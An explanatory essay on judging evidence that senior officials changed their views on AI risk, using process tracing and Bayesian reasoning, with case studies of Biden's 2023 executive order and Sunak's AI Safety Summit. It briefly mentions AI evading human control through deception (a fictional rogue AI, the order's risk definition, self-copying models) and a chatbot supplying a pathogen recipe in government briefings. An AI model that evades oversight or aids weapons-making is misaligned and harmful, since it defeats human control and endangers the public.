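# Reported accounts of senior officials changing their views on AI risk

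## What counts as evidence that an official changed their mind

Since 2023, journalists, advisers and officials have published stories in which a president, prime minister or minister becomes more worried or less worried about artificial intelligence (AI) because of something they saw, read or heard. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly...*, reported for the Associated Press that President Joe Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David before he signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who watched it with him, told the reporters that if Biden had not already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

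In a published account of this kind, the official or somebody else says that the official's view of AI risk changed, and usually gives a reason. AI risk covers possible harms from the technology, from telephone fraud with cloned voices to systems that people can no longer control. Only the official can observe the change of view directly, so everyone else has to work from what people said, wrote and did. Political scientists and historians faced this problem long before AI, and most of their methods carry over.

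### Belief, attention, public language and policy

Reed's remark was about what Biden thought could go wrong. Two days later, Fortune (2023) reported that the film "helped inspire" the order, turning the remark into a claim about the policy's origin.

Accounts tend to conflate four things that can each change without the others. Belief is what the official thinks about the likelihood, severity and timing of harm from AI. Attention is the time and staff the official gives the subject. Public language is what the official says and publishes about it. Policy is what the government does through orders, laws, budgets and appointments.

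Marta Lind, an invented example, is a country's technology minister. In January she thinks the risks of AI are modest, spends an hour a month on the subject, and has never made a speech or issued rules about it. In February fraudsters clone a well-known newsreader's voice, parliament demands answers, and Lind spends two days a week on AI until Easter. She gives AI more attention than before, but she still thinks its risks are modest, and her lawyers tell her that existing fraud law covers the case.

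Suppose the prime minister wants to host an international meeting, and the prime minister's office sends Lind a speech describing AI as one of the gravest dangers of the age. Lind reads it out, so Lind's language changes without any change in belief. Policy can also change on its own. Suppose a large trading partner makes safety tests a condition of selling software there. The ministry copies the rule, and Lind signs it as one of fourteen papers in a folder.

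An official can also change her mind without any public sign of it. Lind reads a technical report on a train and decides that she has been badly wrong about the danger. But because the coalition agreement rules out new regulation and an election is close, she tells only her husband. An outsider who heard the speech but didn't know about the report would think she had changed her mind in the first case and miss the change in the second.

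Research on government suggests that such mismatches are common. Moyson, Scholten and Weible (2017), in *Policy learning and policy change*, reviewed work on how governments learn and concluded that learning rarely leads to policy change. Ideology, interests and power often override what people have learned, and what one person learns may never spread through an organisation. They also describe policymakers as rigid, favouring what they already believe over information that challenges it. If that is right, sudden conversions are uncommon, and a story about one needs better evidence than a story about a minister who grew a little more worried.

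Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, went further and argued that the mismatches are useful, because organisations face conflicting outside demands and win support by letting their talk, decisions and products disagree. Brunsson was writing about organisations, but a minister's speeches and rules are largely the work of one, so neither reliably shows what the minister thinks.

A minister may also adopt a policy for other reasons and come to believe in the danger it addresses only after months of briefings on it. An account that presents the change of mind as the reason for the policy would then reverse cause and effect.

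### Who tells the story, and what they gain

The Journalist's Resource *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory* acknowledges that daily journalism is "often content to quote relevant sources or officials" and leave the explaining to them. This is a serious weakness when the question is whether an official changed their mind, because almost everyone in a position to know has a stake in the answer.

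Only the official knows directly what they believed, but they also have the most at stake in how the story sounds. Officials who reverse a position would usually rather say they learned something than admit they did it for votes. Interviews can still be strong evidence when the reason people give is unflattering and fits the course of events. For example, Fairfield (2015) praises Elisabeth Wood's use of long quotations from South African business leaders, who came to accept democracy because they saw no other way to end the strikes and protests that were disrupting the economy.

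A named adviser was often in the room, and the name lets other people check the story. But the adviser works for the official and benefits when the official looks engaged in the week of a launch. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) deals with this by treating the source as part of the evidence. The interviewer's evidence is that a particular person said something, and the useful question is how likely that person would be to say it if it were untrue. In the paper's example, an adviser close to a president says that Congress accepted a pension reform because the president appealed to the public. The adviser would have little reason to say anything else if that were true, but would also have good reason to tell the same story if the president's chief of staff had bribed members of Congress.

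When a report cites only anonymous "people familiar with the matter", the reader cannot judge what the source stands to gain or lose. The source may be risking a job to correct the record, or may be a press officer. Sometimes anonymity is routine. For example, an administration official briefed reporters on Biden's order the day before he signed it, and Boak and O'Brien explain that White House rules required the official to go unnamed.

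Some accounts come from the persuader, such as a scientist, company head or campaigner who remembers the minister turning pale. Persuaders have an obvious interest in appearing influential. They also see only one meeting, and seldom know who else spoke to the minister that month. Opponents gain from portraying the minister as gullible or as a mouthpiece for some company, and their accounts are usually second-hand. When an opponent grants that the minister's worry was sincere, the admission goes against the opponent's own interest, so it deserves more weight than the same words from an ally.

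Documents come last because they have the fewest of these problems. A contemporaneous record is a document or report made at the time of the event, before anyone knew the outcome, so its writer could not shape it to fit. A post-hoc narrative is an explanation put together afterwards, and it may fit the outcome better than it fits the facts. But people who write documents have motives too. Officials write minutes that flatter the chair, and some write notes to themselves with a future inquiry in mind.

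Several sources may also count as only one piece of evidence. Fairfield and Charman suggest that when two government informants tell a similar story about a policy, a researcher can often treat the pair as a single piece of evidence, whereas a right-wing politician and a trade union leader who agree are better counted separately. They also warn that if a newspaper prints a story in May and an informant tells a researcher the same story in December, the informant may have read it in the newspaper. This is easy to overlook with much-repeated anecdotes.

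### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Process tracing is a method for testing whether one event caused another in a single case. Researchers work out what evidence each possible explanation predicts, then look for it. Mahoney (2012) divides the method into three tasks: establishing that a first event took place, that a later outcome occurred, and that the first caused the second.

Suppose an official named Lind visits an AI laboratory in March and introduces compulsory safety tests in October, and an adviser then tells a newspaper that the visit changed her mind. The visit and the tests are easy to establish, but the tests are a policy, and the adviser's claim is about her beliefs. Whether the visit caused any change in her beliefs is a separate question.

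Van Evera (1997) named the standard tests in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*. He graded a prediction by how certain it is (whether the evidence must exist if the explanation is true) and how unique it is (whether any other explanation would predict the same evidence).

A hoop test checks something that must be true if an explanation is right but could also be true if it is wrong. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. An accused who was elsewhere is innocent, but being there does not prove guilt. The adviser's story about Lind requires that the visit came before she changed her mind. If she had already called for compulsory tests in a speech the previous autumn, the visit did not convert her, though it may have hardened her view. If all her earlier speeches were relaxed about AI risk, the adviser's story is still possible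 and slightly more likely.

A smoking-gun test uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is very probably guilty, but a suspect without one may be guilty too. Lind's smoking gun might be a note she wrote to her chief official on the evening of the visit, admitting she had been wrong and asking for the voluntary code to be stopped. There are few other explanations for such a note, but many ministers who change their minds never write one.

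Van Evera's scheme has two more kinds of test. A doubly decisive test settles the matter either way, as a bank's security film does for a robbery, and such tests are rare. A straw in the wind has little certainty and little uniqueness, and Van Evera admits that most of the predictions researchers work with are straws in the wind. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, shows how a smoking gun can become a straw in the wind, using a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dead racehorse trainer had a surgical knife with him. The knife proves that he meant to harm the horse if it is extraordinary for a trainer to carry one, but is just a hint if it is only a bit odd. Mahoney says that, in general, doubt turns both hoop tests and smoking-gun tests into straws in the wind.

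A private outburst is weak evidence of a change of mind when it comes from a minister prone to outbursts, because the minister may not mean it. In December 1912, for example, Kaiser Wilhelm II met his military leaders and talked of war. Historians uncovered the meeting only in the 1960s, and some treated it as conclusive evidence that the German elite had plotted to start a major war. Critics replied, as Van Evera recounts, that the Kaiser often blew off steam by saying things he did not mean.

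An omission from the record is harder to interpret. Some historians hold that American leaders conspired to seize the Philippines and so brought on the Spanish-American War of 1898. Those leaders' diaries, private letters and official files contain no mention of a conspiracy. Sceptics take that as proof that there was none, while believers answer that good conspirators leave no records. The two sides disagree about how likely a conspiracy was to leave records. Likewise, Lind's diary for March is evidence against the adviser only if Lind usually recorded such things.

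### A worked example

The tests are shorthand for a calculation. A likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is if an explanation is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability that governs how evidence should shift belief, then gives:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

All numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that, before considering any evidence, there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the laboratory visit contributed to Lind's change of view.

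The adviser's anecdote comes out after the rule. If the visit mattered, the chance that somebody would tell such a story is perhaps 50%. If it did not, the chance is still 30%, because aides and reporters look for a vivid scene when a rule is launched. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 4 by 50/30 gives 5 to 12, so the probability that the visit mattered rises from 20% to about 29%.

Suppose an archivist finds a dated private memo in which Lind says the visit changed her mind. Such memos are rare even when the event mattered, so say the chance of one is 30% if the visit mattered. If it did not, the chance is say 2%, because she would have had little reason to write one in March, when there was no rule yet to explain. The likelihood ratio is 15, which raises the odds to 15 to 4, a probability of about 79%. The table also includes a hoop test, an official diary that puts the visit before the decision.

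| Evidence | Chance if the visit mattered | Chance if it did not | 20% becomes, if the evidence turns up | 20% becomes, if a search finds it missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdote after the event | 50% | 30% | 29% | 15% |
| Dated private memo | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |
| Diary puts the visit before the decision | 99% | 60% | 29% | under 1% |

The memo would probably be missing even if the story were true, so its absence lowers the story's probability by only five percentage points. By contrast, the adviser's story is not credible without the diary, which supports it about as much as the anecdote does.

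Even the memo falls short of proof. Fairfield and Charman express likelihood ratios in decibels, so a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. They suggest 30 decibels as the threshold for decisive evidence, and the memo provides about 12. The anecdote provides about 2, which is less than the smallest change in loudness that people notice, about 3 decibels.

Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that the anecdote and the memo are independent. If they are, together they raise the probability from 20% to about 86%. If the adviser was working from the memo while talking to the newspaper, the anecdote adds almost nothing and the probability stays near 79%.

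Methodologists disagree about whether to use numbers. Fairfield and Charman themselves warn that assigning them to qualitative evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness, and suggest reporting the ratios so that readers can supply their own starting probability. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a later reply to critics of the method, defends it against doubts about how to apply it and whether the gains justify the effort. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, thinks the logic helps even researchers who never write down a number, because it makes explicit the judgements they were already making. This seems the right way to use the method for ministers and presidents. If the starting probability that Lind changed her mind is 5% instead of 20%, the anecdote raises it to 8% and the memo to 44%. If it is 50%, they raise it to 63% and 94%. The results depend heavily on the starting guess,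 but the memo raises the probability much more than the anecdote does in each case.

### Five questions for any account

1. When did the story first appear? One that surfaces in the week of a policy launch had a reason to surface whether or not it was true. One that somebody wrote down before there was any policy to explain did not.

2. Who told it? The teller's stake sets the chance of hearing the story if it is false, which is the half of the likelihood ratio that readers tend to forget.

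3. What had the official said before? Without a baseline there is no change to explain. Old speeches, votes and interviews are usually public, which makes this the cheapest hoop test available.

4. What else was going on? Collier advises starting from a plain timeline. Rival explanations need names, too, because "something else caused it" predicts nothing in particular. Fairfield and Charman's illustration is a suspect's glove at a murder scene. It proves little if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it, and a great deal if the other suspect is a stranger. Rivals can also both be true. A film and a year of briefings may each have contributed, and then the question is how much each did.

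5. What did the official do afterwards at some cost? Words alone are weak evidence from anyone with a reason to bluff. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to make themselves believable to other states: tying their hands, so that they will pay at home if they back down, and sinking costs, such as the expense of mobilising troops. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more and found in experiments that all four improve credibility when the costs are high. The step from states to ministers is an analogy, but a fair one. Lind would tie her hands by promising parliament a date for the tests, and sink costs by taking the money from a programme her own voters like. Someone who privately thought the danger small would have little reason to do either, unless the prime minister had ordered it, so it matters whether the official had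 a choice.

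## President Biden and the October 2023 executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress, so most of its roughly 20,000 words set tasks for government departments. The main exception required leading AI developers to give the government their safety test results, under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had to write testing standards, and the Commerce Department had to write guidance on labelling and watermarking AI-generated content (a watermark is a signal built into a picture or recording so that software can recognise its source). Boak and O'Brien reported that agencies had between 90 and 365 days, with the safety and security tasks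 due first. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Journalists have offered several explanations of what moved Biden: a demonstration of ChatGPT, faked images and voices, a Tom Cruise film, advice from Barack Obama, and advisers with ties to one foundation. Some of these explanations concern Biden's beliefs, while others concern only the contents of the order. Most of the journalists' sources worked for Biden at the time.

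### The ChatGPT demonstration

Arati Prabhakar was Biden's chief science adviser. Levy (2024) opens *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, a WIRED interview, with the day in March 2023 when she carried a laptop into the Oval Office. In the next sentence, Levy reports that Biden issued the order. Biden had just given Bruce Springsteen the National Medal of Arts and had joked about a lawsuit between New Jersey, Springsteen's home state, and Delaware, his own. Prabhakar's team asked ChatGPT to explain the case to a first grader, write a legal brief about it, and turn it into a Springsteen song. They also generated a picture of Biden's dog, Commander, sitting behind his desk in the Oval Office. Prabhakar recalled Biden saying, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that."

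CNN had reported the demonstration a year earlier. Diamond's *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, written in the week of 20 June 2023, dates it to early April and names others in the room, including the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and Bruce Reed. The meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs, and Biden ended it by reminding his aides that AI should be a top priority.

Springsteen received his medal on 21 March, so a March demonstration must have fallen in the last ten days of the month, close to the April date. Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, reported for ABC News that a White House official also placed it in April. The two 2023 reports are probably more reliable on the date than the 2024 magazine introduction. The difference matters mainly because a reporter asked Biden on 4 April whether AI was dangerous, and it would help to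 know whether he had seen the demonstration by then.

When Levy asked Prabhakar which issues engaged the president most afterwards, she didn't name one. "The main thing that changed in that period was his sense of urgency," she said, adding that Biden had known about AI before. Her claim is mostly about Biden's attention to AI, and it is more modest than the magazine's opening, which suggests that the order began with the laptop demonstration. Prabhakar ran the demonstration and had good reason to make it sound important, so her restraint makes her account more credible.

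Diamond's report weakens the link further. By the time of the meeting, AI had been a clear priority in the West Wing "for weeks" because of ChatGPT's popularity. Several people familiar with the work gave credit to Zients, who came from the technology sector and became chief of staff in February. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president, described a "wake-up call" across the federal government. On this evidence, the demonstration gave Biden first-hand experience of something his staff had already decided to work on.

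### Fake voices and a Tom Cruise film

When the order came out, Reed told the Associated Press that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". He said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, had seen that AI could write bad poetry, and had heard voice cloning, which can fake a whole conversation from three seconds of a person's speech.

The dog and the poetry almost certainly come from the session that Prabhakar described, so her account and Reed's are two colleagues' memories of much the same meeting and are little stronger as evidence than one account. The official who spoke to Landers and Barr said Biden also saw deepfakes of himself, which are videos that use AI to make a real person appear to do or say something they didn't. Biden confirmed this publicly at the signing, where he said of a fake of himself that he had wondered, "When the hell did I say that?"

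Boak and O'Brien wrote that the possibility of such false images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labelling and watermarking, and that he also wanted to protect older Americans from telephone scams in which the caller sounds like a relative. This is the easiest of the explanations to check because it specifies which provision the experience supposedly led to.

The same article later mentions the *Mission: Impossible* film as a lighter example of how AI kept turning up in Biden's life. Biden "relaxed" with the film at Camp David, and its rogue AI, the Entity, sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed's full remark was that "if he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed assumed that Biden was already worried and claimed, at most, that the film gave him more to worry about. The remark was also a good quote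 to give a reporter in launch week, and Reed could have said it even if the film had made no difference.

The claim that the film "helped inspire" the order came from Hagy and Jones (2023), in the Fortune article *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*. The White House had not revealed that the film was a key factor; one aide had made a single conditional remark. Further down, Hagy and Jones quoted the remark accurately and added that nobody knew when Biden had seen the film, that the order had been "months in the making", and that by Reed's account the president was impressed and alarmed before he watched it. Anyone who read to the end could tell that the headline was wrong, but far more people read headlines than fifth paragraphs, and "Tom Cruise film inspires AI order" is much easier to repeat than a conditional remark.

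### The film against the calendar

The film could have caused the order only if Biden watched it before he decided to issue one. There are enough dated reports to check whether he did.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Zients becomes chief of staff; Biden signs an earlier order telling agencies to root out bias in the AI they use |
| Late March or early April | ChatGPT demonstration in the Oval Office |
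| 4 April | Biden, asked whether AI is dangerous: "It remains to be seen. It could be." |
| May | Biden tells heads of AI companies that their work has "enormous potential and enormous danger" |
| 1 June | Biden tells Air Force cadets that some scientists fear AI could "overtake human thinking and planning" |
| 20 June | Biden meets AI experts in San Francisco; in the same week CNN reports that officials are preparing executive orders |
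| 12 July | The film opens |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments; the White House announces that it is developing an executive order |
| 26 October | Biden and his aides go through the final text |
| 30 October | Biden signs |

Diamond's report appeared about three weeks before the film. By then senior officials had been meeting two or three times a week since the spring, had begun listing existing regulations that could apply to AI, and expected to announce policy actions "including executive orders" over the summer. Even if Camp David had an advance copy of the film, this work started long before Biden could plausibly have seen it.

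The officials who spoke to CNN would not describe the orders they had in mind, so the order Biden signed in the autumn may have grown out of something different. The White House statement of 21 July resolves most of this doubt, because it referred, nine days after the film opened, to an executive order already in development. Biden could in theory have seen the film on its first weekend and demanded an order on the Monday, but nobody has suggested that he did, and the June report would then need another explanation.

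The film did not lead Biden to make AI a priority or to issue an order. It is also unlikely to have produced the order's main ideas. The July commitments already included safety testing before release and watermarking of AI-generated audio and images, and in June officials expected the companies to announce privacy and safety promises within weeks.

The film could have had a smaller effect. Staff had more than three months between its release and the final text, and Biden was involved in the drafting. The last review, on 26 October, was scheduled for 30 minutes and ran to 70, in a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas and the choice of a new House speaker. A recent film about a machine nobody can switch off might have made him more patient in that meeting, or more willing to ask about loss of control. The only evidence for any such effect is Reed's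 sentence, and Reed did not claim that much. The date of the Camp David screening and successive drafts of the order would help show whether it did. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can begin to request Biden's White House papers in January 2030.

### From "could be" to "enormous danger"

The nearest thing to a baseline for Biden's views is an answer he gave on 4 April 2023, while opening a meeting of his science advisory council. According to the official transcript, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers on Science* (2023), he was asked "do you think AI is dangerous?" and replied "It remains to be seen. It could be." The wire story Fortune ran as *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products that they must address* (2023) shortened the last part to "Could be." He gave this answer before the council briefed him in private on the risks and opportunities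 of AI, a briefing Ambrose (2023) reported in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*.

That answer is weak evidence that Biden changed his mind before the October order. A few minutes earlier, in his opening remarks, he had called for action on AI's potential risks to society, the economy and national security, and had said that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. Those remarks already contained most of the order's argument. His reply to the reporter was less emphatic than the prepared remarks, as improvised replies often are, and a cautious president might have given it whatever he thought.

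His language grew stronger after that. In May he spoke of "enormous danger" to company heads. In his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* (2023) on 1 June, he said that he had met eight leading AI scientists in his office and that some were "very worried" that AI could overtake human thinking and planning. He did not tell the cadets that he shared this fear. The speech came almost six weeks before the film featuring the Entity was released, so Biden already knew the idea of a machine surpassing its makers. At a news conference the same month he called the scale of the coming technological change "staggering", which can express either worry or admiration.

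The demonstration's role in this change depends on its date, which is missing. If Prabhakar gave it in March, Biden had already been amazed by ChatGPT when he said "It remains to be seen", but was not yet alarmed. If she gave it after 4 April, that reply shows his view before the demonstration, and his stronger language came soon after it. Even then, he was also hearing from scientists, company heads and his own council in the same weeks, and any of them could account for the change.

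On 4 April Biden compared AI with social media, which he said had shown the harm powerful technologies can do without safeguards, especially to young people's mental health. Officials gave Diamond the same motive in June, and Boak and O'Brien repeated it in October, reporting that Biden thought the government had been late to deal with social media. The April remark matters most because Biden made it before there was an order to justify. It implies that he fitted AI into a view he already held about technology companies.

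Biden also had good political reasons to sign the order, which would have applied even if his beliefs about AI had not changed since 2021. Keegan (2023), in *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address*, noted that surveys showed broad public support for regulation and that some executives had "practically begged" for it. Labour and civil rights groups, important allies of Biden, were pressing the White House to address harms that were already happening. The European Union was finishing its own AI law, and Vice President Kamala Harris was about to attend the British government's AI summit, which helps to explain why the order came out that week.

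### Reed's own views and Obama's advice

Reed is the main source on Biden's state of mind, so his own views matter. AI was on Reed's policy list in early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT's public release. That shows he was paying attention to AI early, but not how dangerous he thought it was. He has said that a meeting with the Center for Humane Technology strengthened his belief that AI needed action. The center is a non-profit known for campaigning against the harms of social media, and in the spring of 2023 its founders were warning that companies were racing to release AI systems faster than anyone could make them safe.

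This account is about Reed and should not be retold as one about Biden. "Hardened" also implies that Reed already held the belief. The account still matters for Biden because Reed oversaw AI policy in the White House, so his worry could have shaped the order without changing Biden's views, and because an alarmed aide may be quick to see alarm in his boss. Biden also heard from the center directly. Its executive director, Tristan Harris, was among the guests in San Francisco on 20 June, according to GOBankingRates' *Biden Met With AI Experts on Safeguarding Economy and More*. So was Jim Steyer, chief executive of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, where Reed is now head of AI. That job gives Reed a continuing interest in portraying the White House as having taken AI risk seriously, though he gave the film quote while still in government.

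Obama's role became public the same week as the order. The headline on Landers and Barr's article was that he had helped to "draft" it, but the aides they spoke to described a looser role. Obama met industry leaders, academics and campaigners, pressed companies on national security as well as bias and discrimination, and talked with congressional leaders, including Chuck Schumer, about how to regulate AI. Biden and Obama discussed AI over lunch in June. TheBlaze, citing NBC News, also reported a phone call that month in which the two agreed on the goal of getting the most from the technology while limiting its risks. Biden then asked Obama to consult with his team, and Obama kept in touch with Zients, Reed and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan.

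Zients confirmed on the record that Obama's advice had been "critical" to the administration's strategy. This praise proves little, because aides to both men benefited from linking a popular former president to a new policy. It is more informative that none of them claimed Obama had changed Biden's mind. The two men already agreed in June, when the policy work was months old. Obama may well have shaped the order, and may have helped persuade companies to sign the earlier voluntary commitments, but he became involved too late to explain why Biden took up the subject.

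### Advisers with ties to Open Philanthropy

Reporters and the administration's opponents have offered a less flattering explanation, which is the influence of Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). The foundation, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave large sums to work on catastrophic risks from AI. Politico reported in October 2023 that it was funding AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies through a fellowship programme. In December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from the foundation that year, had helped with the executive order, including its reporting requirements for powerful models. Critics argued that one donor's preoccupation with future catastrophe was drawing attention away from harms people already suffered,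 and that strict rules would suit large companies better than small ones.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used papers released under the Freedom of Information Act to trace the hiring of Ben Buchanan, who became the White House's special adviser on AI. Jason Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, brought Buchanan in from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it each month. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also a major investor in the AI company Anthropic's first funding round in early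 2021.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that such arrangements raised "reasonable concerns" that the fellows were serving their organisations' funders. He claimed that large AI companies were in effect steering Biden's policy from inside the government.

Buchanan rejected the charge, telling the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He said he had devoted his whole career to making sure that the United States leads China in AI and that the technology is safe. Congress had passed the personnel law to bring technical academics into government, and presidents of both parties had used it to hire AI experts.

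Buchanan would probably deny it either way, so his denial is weak evidence. The documents are better evidence, because officials wrote them simply to process a hire. They show who hired Buchanan and who paid him, but not that a donor told anyone what to recommend, and the Examiner points out that donors often support people who already agree with them. Its main example of policy influence is the restriction on exports of advanced chips to China, which is separate from the 2023 order. Matheny had left the White House 16 months before Biden signed the order and was running RAND by the time of the signing, so Politico's RAND story is more relevant to the order than the Examiner's documents are.

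None of this evidence is about what Biden believed. If the critics are right, advisers wrote their concerns into an order that the president signed for his own reasons, and his views on AI might not have changed. If they are wrong, Biden wanted an order on AI safety and his staff hired people who knew the subject. Most of what the reporters found is consistent with both accounts.

### Which provisions fit which influence

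*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) provides another way to test the stories, because an experience that shaped the order should be reflected in at least one of its provisions.

| Part of the order | What it required | Claimed influence that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4.5, synthetic content | Commerce Department to study ways of labelling, authenticating and detecting AI-made images, video, audio and text, then write guidance | Fake images and videos of Biden; voice cloning |
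| Section 8, consumer protection | Encouragement for the telecommunications regulator to combat robocalls made worse by AI | Biden's worry about scam calls to older people |
| Section 4.2, reporting | Developers of the largest models to report on training, security and safety tests | The July commitments; RAND and other advisers |
| Section 4.3, cybersecurity | Assessments of risk to critical infrastructure; trials of AI to find and fix flaws in government software | Sullivan's staff; the cybersecurity talk at the April meeting |
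| Section 4.4, biological and other weapons | Homeland Security to assess how AI could help people make weapons; screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Expert and company briefings; advisers |
| Sections 6 and 7, workers and civil rights | Guidance on jobs, discrimination and government use of AI | Labour and civil rights groups; the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |

The order's text fits Reed's account of the fakes well. The section on synthetic content covers audio as well as pictures, and the robocall clause deals with something close to the scam that Boak and O'Brien say Biden had in mind. But these are among the order's less demanding provisions. Section 4.5 produced reports and guidance, and no private company had to watermark anything. The legally binding duty applied to developers of very large models, and it concerned dangers that the stories about Biden hardly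 mention.

Biology is the clearest case. The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* noted that the biosecurity provisions might surprise readers of an order on AI. Nothing in the Springsteen song, the picture of the dog or the cloned voice leads to the lower threshold, so specialists must have supplied it.

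One candidate is Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. In 2023 he went to the office building beside the West Wing with a small box of test tubes holding ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly. An AI chatbot had given him the recipe. Hersman and Nelson (2026) retell the story in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*. *How to solve AI biosecurity* dates the visit to the spring, early enough to have influenced the drafting of the order. The story appeared in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), nine months after the order. It is as appealing as the film anecdote, but the published accounts put White House officials in the room and don't mention Biden.

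The work behind the test tubes is better documented. That December, Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* that his company had been testing language models for biological risk since February. The team asked the models several dozen questions covering every step towards a weapon, each at least ten times. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost all the questions accurately at least some of the time, and versions from a few months earlier did markedly worse. In a small trial with RAND, teams with a language model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams with only the internet, but the scientific side of their plans was no better.

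Anthropic had commissioned the first tests, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Senate in July 2023 that every official the company had briefed found the results "disquieting", as Fox News reported. He was describing how well his own briefing had worked, so the word deserves some caution. The names also overlap with those in the funding dispute, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and his foundation had funded RAND. A critic would see this as the network's influence, while a sceptic of that theory would answer that very few people in 2023 could test whether a chatbot helps to make a virus, and that any White House would have ended up talking to them.

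There is no published account of Biden being shaken by an AI hacking demonstration. Officials had an ordinary but sufficient reason to include cybersecurity in the order. Diamond reported in June that Sullivan and his team were developing policies on it, which is how most provisions of executive orders come about.

The order's closest match to the film is a phrase in its definitions. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. Its three examples of such risks were help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last of these also describes the Entity quite well. But Biden had already talked about AI overtaking human planning on 1 June, the companies' July commitments had mentioned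 models that might copy themselves, and researchers had worried about loss of control for years. If a draft from before 12 July contains the phrase, the film did not influence the wording.

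## Rishi Sunak and the decision to hold the 2023 AI Safety Summit

Rishi Sunak, Britain's Conservative prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, announced the AI Safety Summit in June 2023, about ten weeks after his government published a plan for AI that put economic growth first. The summit opened at Bletchley Park two days after Biden signed his order. Vice President Harris attended, as did ministers from more than two dozen countries, including China.

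The government's public language, at least, changed in those ten weeks. The best-known account of the change describes a meeting on 24 May between Sunak and the heads of three AI companies in the cabinet room at 10 Downing Street. Two unnamed people later told TIME that he wanted to know why the three had signed a public warning about the dangers of AI. The warning was not published until 30 May, six days after the meeting.

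### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The government publishes its "pro-innovation" white paper; an open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the largest models |
| April | Sunak announces a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce; the investor Ian Hogarth publishes "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the Financial Times |
| 19 May | UKTN reports Sunak's call for "guardrails", made on the flight to the G7 summit in Japan |
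| 24 May | Sunak meets Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit, a day before he meets Biden at the White House |
| 12 June | Sunak tells a London technology conference that the three companies will give Britain early access to their models |
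| Later in June | Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce |
| 10 August | The government names Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as Sunak's representatives for the summit |
| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place |

The white paper left AI to existing regulators, who would police its uses but not the underlying models. It called specific rules for foundation models "premature", as quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The taskforce was also set up with industry in mind, to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in AI and spread the use of reliable models. The government turned it towards safety only in June. Hogarth had signed the March letter calling for a pause and had written in his article that "we are not powerless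 to slow down this race", so appointing him clearly signalled the new direction.

British politicians had voiced fears about AI and proposed a summit before Sunak became prime minister. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed holding a global summit on the ethics of AI in London by the end of 2019. In 2019 Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". The national AI strategy of 2021 ended with a section proposing work on catastrophic risks. Despite these precedents, Sunak's government took the approach it did in its white paper.

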